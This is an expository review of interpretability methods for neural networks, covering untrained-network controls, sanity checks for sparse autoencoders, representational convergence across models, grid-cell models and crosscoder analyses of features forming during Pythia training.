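Ablation cannot replace an untrained control. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units that were most active for an image with no dots and less active as the number of dots rose. Removing these units specifically impaired the network's judgement of zero, but it would have done so equally if the units had come from the initial weights rather than from training.

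### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers looked specifically for number units, whereas SAEs with automatic labels yield thousands of candidate features without anyone specifying a concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure can distinguish a trained language model from a random one. The study used openly available Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

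They trained SAEs on the activity of five versions of each model:

- The normal trained model.
- The model at step 0, with its actual initial weights.
- A model with new random weights throughout, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the network.
- The same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, before the first layer.
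- A noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh random numbers each time it occurred. The same word therefore never looked the same twice.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature had activated on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. This is a substitute for correlating predicted with actual activity. It takes less compute, and the two measures tend to agree.

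In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. On other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs a layer's activity, the trained and random models also tended to be closer to each other than to the noise control. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the features in an SAE's dictionary came from training.

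Examples from the random models help explain the scores. One feature in the middle of the 6.9-billion-weight model at step 0 was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. Another feature, in a model with new random weights, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. These features are easy to describe and predict because each one is active on a particular string of letters.

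A random network can support such features because it treats the same token consistently. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible ingredients, almost all of them zero for any given word, and D gives each ingredient a direction. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the list z has not, so an SAE may be able to recover it from the output. Real networks also apply non-linear functions between layers. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such functions preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Even when the input was pure noise, the output was fairly easy to describe with a few active entries. The features could therefore come from the structure of the text, the effect of random layers, or both. The simulations do not establish which matters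 more for Pythia.

### A measure that does separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to contain more abstract features, and looked for a measure that would detect them. For each feature, they took the passages on which it was most active and calculated how its activity was distributed over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

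H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t).

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. A feature whose activity is split equally among four words, such as "coach", "tutor", "teacher" and "instructor", has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more general concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. But high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because it was highest in the noise control, whose features were spread over many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture.

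The two measures are more informative together. In the random versions of the largest model, features that were active on a wider range of tokens generally had worse descriptions. In the trained version, some features had both high entropy and high scores, so they were active on many different words and a description could still predict when they would be active. One such feature was active in passages about economic development. The claim about training is much better supported for features of this kind, even though the average score could not support it.

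People sometimes cite two earlier results in reply to the whole criticism. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues, studying single-layer language models, found clearly better interpretability scores for trained models than for random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap in chess models, with SAEs recovering much more meaningful structure from the trained models.

These results show that an SAE analysis can pass an untrained control, and they are consistent with the Pythia experiments. The one-layer result fits the larger gap in small models. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a random network that only distinguishes between words will appear to have concepts. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, depends on the arrangement of several pieces, and no single symbol in the record of a game identifies it. An untrained control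 is therefore most important when the concept is easy to read from the input.

### Random parts inside the tool

The Pythia experiments randomised the network but not the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead randomised parts of the SAE and used trained language models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE's encoder determines which dictionary entries are active, and its decoder gives each entry the direction it adds when the SAE reconstructs the layer's activity. Korznikov and colleagues tested three baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the random directions could shift slightly during the SAE's training. In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, so chance largely determined when each entry was active.

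These baselines scored about as well as a normal SAE on three tests, though they should have done much worse if high scores depended on finding the model's own features. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the normal SAE scored 0.90. On a test of whether single entries identify concepts such as the sentiment of a review, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. The third test used the entries to edit facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The baselines scored 0.73 on this test and the SAE 0.72.

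The decoder with slightly movable directions is very unlikely to have found the model's features by luck. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions lie in a 2,304-dimensional space, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of 73,728 dictionary entries could reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A dictionary can therefore score well even if its directions are almost arbitrary.

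The two decoder baselines were only partly random, though, because their encoders still learned from the trained model's activity. An interpretability score depends only on when an entry is active, so the entries may have followed real patterns in the model even though their directions were arbitrary. The random encoder is a stricter test of this, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7. The fact-editing score also depended on the baseline, at 0.73 with movable directions and about 0.56 with completely fixed ones. The normal SAE was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on fact editing and in all 30 on reconstruction accuracy.

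An experiment with artificial data confirms that an SAE can reconstruct activity well and still miss most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

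These comparisons bear on one alternative to the training claim, that the analysis tool supplied the feature. They are not evidence about what training did to Gemma, because they all used the same trained network. If an SAE with random directions yields an entry labelled "words expressing kindness", a similar entry from a normal SAE is poor evidence that the model has a direction for kindness, so it would be premature to ask how training produced that direction.

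### A test against many random networks

A single untrained network may be unusual, so a sound control needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general procedure. A researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the network B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, including the training of a new probe, and counts how often the random networks do at least as well:

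p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

A low p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so a result can pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only if none of the 20 matches.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe. The simplest predicts whether a film review is positive or negative from the activity of the language model BERT, averaged over the text. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Even a random network produces different patterns of activity for "awful" and "wonderful", and a probe trained on labelled reviews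 can probably use these differences.

Parts of speech gave a more favourable result. Most layers that had beaten a simple baseline no longer stood out when compared with random networks, but the middle layers did. Earlier research had found grammatical information to be most accessible in those layers.

In the last experiment, a probe read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model as it processed their names. The random copies of the model kept the trained embeddings and received new weights only in the layers above them. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on these copies. Because the copies shared the trained embeddings, the comparison measures what the later layers added. If the probe had done equally well on the copies, training could still have put the geographic information into the embeddings.

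As this case shows, what a control tests depends on the choice of random network. For the training claim, the natural comparison is with the network's own initial weights, which it would still have if it had not been trained. Starting from those weights also lets researchers follow individual features from the beginning of a run. A comparison with random weights that match the trained ones in size tests only whether the arrangement of the weights matters. The two comparisons can give different results. Heap and colleagues found that their size-matched models resembled the trained model more closely than the model at step 0 did. *The Dead Salmons* also allows researchers to shuffle the labels instead of the weights. This guards against chance correlations but cannot test the training claim, because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

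The paper calls this kind of correction a very low bar. A probe that performs better on the trained network than on every random network has detected something that depends on training, but several incompatible descriptions of it may still fit.

### Which ingredient mattered

A trained network differs from its untrained control because of the data, their order, the objective and the optimiser, so comparing the two networks cannot show which of these is responsible for a difference. Similarly, if a pill contains several active substances, comparing it with a placebo can show whether the pill works, but finding out which substance is responsible takes further groups that receive one without the others.

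If number units are present in an untrained network, training is unnecessary for units that pass the original test. The photographs must then be unnecessary too, since they enter only through training. But the units could depend on the range of the random weights or on the dot images, which differ in many ways that a network can detect, so the control does not establish the role of the architecture. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* attributes the number sense to the architecture and learning together. Separating their effects would require testing both trained networks and untrained networks with different architectures.

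An untrained control can show that training made a difference, but not why. Zhang and Wu's number-trained network had far more number-selective units than either the untrained network or the one trained on photographs. But it differed from the photograph-trained network in both its images and its task. The dot images might have produced the number units even if the task had been to name the shapes, or the number task might have produced them even with photographs of birds.

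Brandes and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the task. They trained networks on the same collection of images, some to name the objects and others to count them. They then trained decoders to read the number of objects from each layer's activity. The decoders became much more accurate in the deeper layers of the networks that had learned to count, but they improved less in the network that had only learned to name objects and remained poor throughout. The learning rates also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the objective, but it suggests that the objective made number easy to decode.

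## Separately trained networks: where features agree and where they differ

Besides comparing a trained network with an untrained control, researchers can compare networks trained separately with different seeds, architectures, data or objectives. A feature that all of them learn presumably comes from something they share, while one that only some learn presumably comes from something that sets those networks apart. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called these two kinds of reasoning the methods of agreement and difference.

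Agreement is easiest to interpret when only one thing varies. Suppose 19 of 20 networks that differ only in their seeds develop a unit that responds to faces. The feature then doesn't depend on the accidents of a single run. But the networks share their architecture, data, objective and optimiser, and the agreement doesn't show which of these mattered. It doesn't even show that training mattered. Zhang and Wu found number units in networks with random weights, as did the KAIST team, so networks can agree on a feature across seeds before they are trained.

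### Two hypotheses about convergence

The best-known claim of this kind covers networks that differ in much more than their seeds. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks represent data more similarly as they grow larger. On the paper's project page, they propose that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The intuition is that a photograph and its caption describe the same world, so a network that models either kind of data well should end up modelling that world. The name refers to Plato, who regarded physical objects as imperfect copies of ideal forms.

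Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For every item i, one finds its k = 10 nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

s = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If the ten images nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse and the ten captions nearest to its caption share two items, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models.

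The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a similar claim about thinking systems in general. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are "natural", in that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. For example, the temperature of a gas condenses the motion of countless molecules into one number that is enough for many predictions. In *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, McDougall (2021) reports a distinction between a "unique" version, in which people and AI systems will converge on one definitive abstraction, and a weaker "useful" version. If the unique version were true, a match between a feature and a human concept would have a simple explanation, because the structure of the world would have led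 both the network and people to it.

Similarity scores like the one above cannot establish that explanation for any particular feature, because they compare whole layers. In *Universality*, Yao and Feucht (2024) contrast these scores with the search for "Rosetta neurons", individual units in different models that respond to the same pattern. Two layers can give every input the same neighbours without sharing any such unit, because rotating a layer's activity preserves all distances but changes what each unit responds to. To show that many networks learn a number unit, researchers therefore have to look for that unit in each network.

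### Calibrating a similarity score

Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. One is width, the number of values, d, that represent each item. Many studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is roughly a correlation between two tables of pairwise similarities, one from each network. Even for unrelated representations, the expected CKA is above zero, and it grows with d/n, where n is the number of items. In Huh and colleagues' setting, d/n reached 8. The neighbour score has a much lower baseline that does not depend on width. With k neighbours it is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items.

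The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layers will correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score tends to be by chance.

The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image goes with the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

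s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one has a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. (These numbers are invented.) Both calibrated scores are about 0.14, so the apparent gain from size was an artefact.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

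The conclusion about the overall arrangement may be premature. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, because the threshold rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They regard global convergence as an open question.

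Shuffling captions, like shuffling labels, leaves the networks trained, so it cannot replace a control with random weights. That control may add little when one network receives photographs and the other receives their captions, because random networks would be unlikely to produce matching features. It matters more when two vision networks receive the same photographs, because even random weights preserve some of the similarities between images.

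### How far the agreement goes

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car was one in the same pose, whereas the language model's was a caption naming the same model of car. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

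Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall comes from the measure. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer to the original item than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test measures agreement about finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to one hundredth of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. But the change of scale cannot explain why image and text models lost nearly all their agreement with each other while pairs of models within a modality kept most of theirs. Image and text models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

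Researchers also disagree about whether language models still come to resemble vision models more as they improve. In Koepke and colleagues' sample of 55 language models, recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced the weaker trend partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a test of general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a test of school mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement with the vision model.

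These are associations across published models, so they do not show that becoming more capable makes a model's representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data researchers feed it when they compare models, and the effect of the captions illustrates this. An explanation of agreement that refers only to the models is therefore unlikely to be complete.

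### A proof for deep linear networks

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence: greater capacity, a bias of training toward simple solutions, and the pressure of having to perform many tasks at once. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, found a different one in a model that is simple enough to solve exactly. It is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions between them. Its trainable layers W₁ to W_D sit between two fixed matrices:

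f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x.

The fixed matrices stand in for the rest of a larger network. Two networks may differ in their fixed matrices and in the number and size of their layers. Each also receives the inputs through its own invertible transformation, which roughly models a difference in modality, but the labels are the same. Ziyin and Chuang proved that, under certain assumptions, every trainable layer of one network will represent the inputs the same way as every trainable layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale.

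Surprisingly, low loss does not favour this solution. For example, if a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is 6 times the input plus random noise, any two weights whose product is 6, such as 1 and 6 or 2 and 3, give the lowest possible loss. In a layer with many units, the corresponding choices change which inputs the network represents similarly, and almost none of them produce agreement between networks.

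Stochastic gradient descent breaks the tie. Because it takes steps of finite size on random batches, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient,

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is the one for a single example. In the two-weight network, the second term is proportional to w₁² + w₂² once the loss is at its lowest. That sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and at its minimum of 12 when both weights are √6. In larger networks, the same preference singles out a representation that does not depend on the fixed matrices or on how the inputs were transformed.

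In this model, the networks agree because of the optimiser. All the candidate solutions compute the same function and have the same loss, so the shared representation is no more useful for the task than the ones training did not produce. So agreement between networks is not, in general, evidence for the usefulness claim.

The proof assumes that the noise in the labels is independent of the inputs, that the layers are wide enough for the task, and that training reaches a minimum of the combined objective. Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that would break the result. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours solutions that depend on how the inputs were transformed, although it selects the same solution in the two-weight example. If training took infinitely small steps, the outcome would depend on the initial weights. Transforming the labels differently for each network also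 destroys the agreement, and giving each network information that the other lacks can destroy it too.

Real networks are non-linear and are often trained with weight decay, and Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA between real models at around 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. The proof therefore shows that a shared optimiser can produce agreement, but not that it does so in language models. Shi and colleagues likewise proved that the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs of a simple linear network that reconstructs its input. Several of their predictions failed when they tested trained networks that did not meet their theorems' assumptions.

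### What the networks share

The data is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Ziyin and Chuang cite an earlier study that found no agreement between models trained on completely unrelated data. But data reflects both the world and what people thought worth photographing or mentioning in a caption. *An Ontology of Representations* makes this criticism of both convergence hypotheses, arguing that models are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". A feature could therefore match a human concept because of what people chose to record, even if the concept does not stand out in the world itself.

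Shared architecture could also explain some of the agreement, since many vision and language models now use similar designs. If researchers run the same kind of SAE on two models and have the same language model label the results, some of the resemblance between the two lists of features may also come from the SAE and the labels. This concern has some empirical support, because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones.

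Agreement between networks doesn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns, in discussing the Platonic hypothesis, that similar internal structure may reflect a spurious correlation. If photographs of cows usually include grass and captions about cows usually mention farms, a vision model that tracks grass and a language model that tracks farm words could agree about which items belong together, even though neither represents cows.

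To find out which shared factor a feature depends on, researchers have to vary each factor and see whether the feature disappears. The most thorough example comes from neuroscience and concerns features that match a type of brain cell rather than a human concept.

### Grid cells

A grid cell is a nerve cell that fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular lattice of triangles. Researchers discovered grid cells about twenty years ago in a part of the rat's brain called the medial entorhinal cortex. The cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position, but the spacing varies from module to module. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, each fire at one or a few seemingly arbitrary locations.

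Grid cells probably help animals with path integration, which is tracking their position by adding up their own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the evidence in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*. In one experiment, mice with impaired grid cells became worse at path integration, though their other spatial cells were intact. The lattice also suits the task. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is.

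Starting in 2018, several teams trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to do path integration. They found units that resembled grid cells and attributed the resemblance to training on the task. If they were right, the match would also suggest why the brain has grid cells.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, followed by a series of velocities, and had to report where it was. The researchers varied the architecture, the optimiser, the seed and how the network reported its position. Most networks learned the task with an error below 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. The criterion was lenient, since a network needed only one unit with a high enough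 score for hexagonal symmetry. The researchers had also concentrated their search around settings that earlier papers had used to obtain grids.

Whether networks developed grids depended on the format of the output. Grids did not appear in networks that output their position as coordinates, or in networks whose output units each responded most at one location and less with distance from it, following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. They appeared when the target for each output unit was a narrow bump minus a wider one, so that a ring of inhibition surrounded the unit's preferred location. The version that worked is a "difference of softmaxes", in which each set of bumps is first scaled to add up to one. Some of the earlier papers had described a slightly different formula from the one in their code, and the formula in the papers did not produce grids.

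A frequency analysis explains why the ring matters. In one dimension, the strength of a wave of frequency q in such a curve is

F(q) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² q²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² q²/2),

where the α's are the heights of the narrow and wide bumps and the σ's are their widths. With only a narrow bump of height 1 and width 1, F is 1 at q = 0, 0.61 at q = 1 and 0.01 at q = 3, so the slowest variation dominates. Subtracting a bump of height 0.5 and width 2 changes these values to 0, 0.47 and 0.01. The target now favours a particular frequency, and the network's units tend to develop patterns that repeat at about that frequency. The programmer therefore sets the spacing of the grid by choosing the width of the bumps. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing grew with this width, and that almost all the networks developed only one module.

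The grids were also fragile. In a dense search of closely related output formats, one of 1,086 runs produced better grids than the usual format, but two runs with that run's settings and different random seeds did poorly. When the researchers gave the output units several preferred locations and a range of widths, as real place cells have, the networks performed the task equally well but had no grids.

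Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that different objectives can lead to the same representation, which makes it hard to infer an objective from a match. One objective can also have several solutions, and the brain may use one while a network uses another. The share of their networks with grids depends on which settings they included, so it is not in any natural sense the probability that path integration produces grids.

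Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed the theory behind the critical output format, published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and others replied in two further papers. Part of the dispute was about how finely the settings must be tuned. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider tuning a decisive objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the output format a more serious problem, because there is no evidence that place cells have the ring of inhibition.

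Their review also separates the hexagonal pattern from the lattices' common orientation, which the original claim had treated together. The output format accounts for the hexagons, since the ring of inhibition can produce them without any path integration. However, the resulting lattices fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. When a network must also do path integration, the lattices line up, as they do within a real module.

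To examine the other ingredients, Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for position under different requirements, using few units and no negative activity. A "linear" measure of quality rewards a code for separating two positions further even when they are already easy to tell apart, whereas a "non-linear" measure rewards only separating positions that are still easy to confuse.

| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
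|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Non-linear | Cells active at several irregular locations | Several modules of grid cells |

If units are plentiful, place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for position that also supports path integration, under biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. On this account, path integration is necessary for grid cells but far from sufficient. A later network by Schaeffer and others fits the account, since it developed several aligned modules after training with path integration and other such constraints.

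Even units that match grid cells well may not do what grid cells do. In some networks that learned path integration, units that are active in parallel bands seem to do the integration, and the networks can keep track of their position without their grid units. Nobody has yet reported a trained network with the mechanism that the brain appears to use, in which some cells respond to both a grid location and a direction of movement.

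### Two networks that draw the same skull

The path-integration networks solved the same task in different ways, but they also had different output formats. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs are practically identical. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Since each input corresponds to one point in the picture, one can draw the activity of every unit as a picture too.

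One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, each generated by a network. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. The program then made random changes to the parents' networks, such as changing weights or adding units and connections. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular image, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull.

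In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides are not symmetrical until the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others.

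Looking only at single units could miss orderly features that lie along directions across many units in the trained network, but Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast when they tried other directions, including random ones in weight space. The disorder also remained when they used a more standard type of unit, and two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

The comparison shows that even a network's behaviour on every possible input does not determine its features. A network can draw the skull without a unit for the mouth, so the task alone does not explain why the evolved network has one. People's choices may be part of the explanation. In each generation, visitors selected pictures that looked meaningful to them, which could have favoured networks in which small changes produce variations that people recognise.

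It is much less clear which difference between the evolved and trained networks explains the trained network's fractured representations. The two were produced by different search methods, and only the evolved network grew gradually, without a fixed target and with human judges involved. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the fracturing to gradient descent as such, and expect that evolution toward a fixed target would often produce it too. Changing one factor at a time, for instance by evolving networks to match the finished skull, would help separate these explanations.

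The study also used only three pictures, all from a collection that researchers already knew for its well-organised networks, and each network learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy problem, and offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Their evidence for that hypothesis includes answers from GPT-3, an older language model, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. This suggests that GPT-3 did not use one general method of addition for both questions. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the skull example shows that correct outputs are compatible with either kind of representation.

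## Checkpoints: watching features form

Checkpoints directly record how a network's features formed. The network's output does not reveal this history, as the two skull networks illustrate. Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture, initial weights and objective, and differ only in how much training they have had. If the measuring tool is sound, a difference between two checkpoints must come from the training updates between them.

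### What counts as the same feature

A direction across many units is harder to find again in a later checkpoint than a single unit, which has a fixed place in the network. Suppose a language model marks plural nouns along one direction at step 2,000 and along another, 60 degrees away, at step 50,000. The feature may have rotated, or it may have faded while another feature replaced it. Choosing between these descriptions requires a rule for what counts as the same feature.

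One way to track a feature is to keep the human label fixed and train a new probe for it at every checkpoint. This shows when the concept becomes readable but would miss a change in the mechanism behind it. Training a separate SAE on every checkpoint requires no label, but each dictionary then has its own numbering. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that matching the entries is error-prone, because even SAEs that differ only in their seeds learn partly different features. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, reduced the problem by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's trained SAE, so that an entry keeps its number.

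### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activity of several networks at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied it to the checkpoints of a single run. They gave every checkpoint the same text and recorded the activity of one layer, aₜ(x), where t is the checkpoint and x is a token in its context. The crosscoder combines all these recordings into one list of feature activities:

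f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b).

Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ, and σ sets weak entries to zero. The list f(x) is the same for all checkpoints. From it, the crosscoder reconstructs each checkpoint's activity separately:

âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) d(i,t) + cₜ.

Here d(i,t) is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. The direction can rotate from one checkpoint to the next while the feature keeps its number. (The terms b and cₜ are constants.) The crosscoder learns by minimising

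Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖d(i,t)‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second penalizes every feature in use at each checkpoint. The function Ω grows with the size of the feature's contribution, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Ge and colleagues use the decoder norm, ‖d(i,t)‖, which is the length of the direction, to tell whether a feature is present at a checkpoint. Suppose a model has a feature for plural nouns at step 50,000 but not at step 100. Because the list is shared, the feature is active on "teachers" for both checkpoints. At step 100, any contribution from it would add something that the model's activity does not contain, increasing both the error and the penalty. Training the crosscoder therefore shrinks the feature's norm at step 100 to nearly zero. Plotting the norm against the training step then shows when the feature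 appears, grows or fades.

As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint to predict when each feature would be active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features were harder to read where the norm was small. This supports using the norm as a measure of a feature's strength. But the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the check cannot show that the crosscoder was right to treat activity at different checkpoints as one feature.

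### What formed in Pythia, and when

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random initial weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later times. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed around then and lasted that long was present for nearly all of the remaining training.

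The directions also changed sharply around step 1,000, when a typical feature's direction became nearly perpendicular to its earlier one. After that, the direction rotated more slowly, and at the end of training it still resembled what it had been just after the change.

Comparing each feature with step 0 gives it an untrained control. This supports the training claim for features that emerged later and counts against it for those present from the start. Xu, Wang and colleagues found a similar division in Pythia-410M with their chain of SAEs. Features for a single token, such as "century", were typically present from the first checkpoints, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. One broader feature responded to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". A feature's direction often kept drifting after its meaning had settled.

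To find out whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). Features rated more complex tended to peak later in training (r = 0.309, p = 0.002). The tendency is probably real, but r² is only 0.095, so complexity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in timing. If complex patterns are rarer in text, the model has fewer chances to learn them, which could explain part of the correlation.

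### Previous-token and induction heads

The best-known sequence in language models involves two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head draws on the token just before the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

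At the first mention of "Ada Lovelace", a previous-token head records in the model's activity at "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before. At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that information to locate "Lovelace" and copy it.

Ge and colleagues tracked the corresponding features rather than the heads. They counted a feature as a previous-token feature if it was active after one particular token, whatever the current token was. An induction feature had to be active on the second "Ada" in such a pattern but not on the first. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

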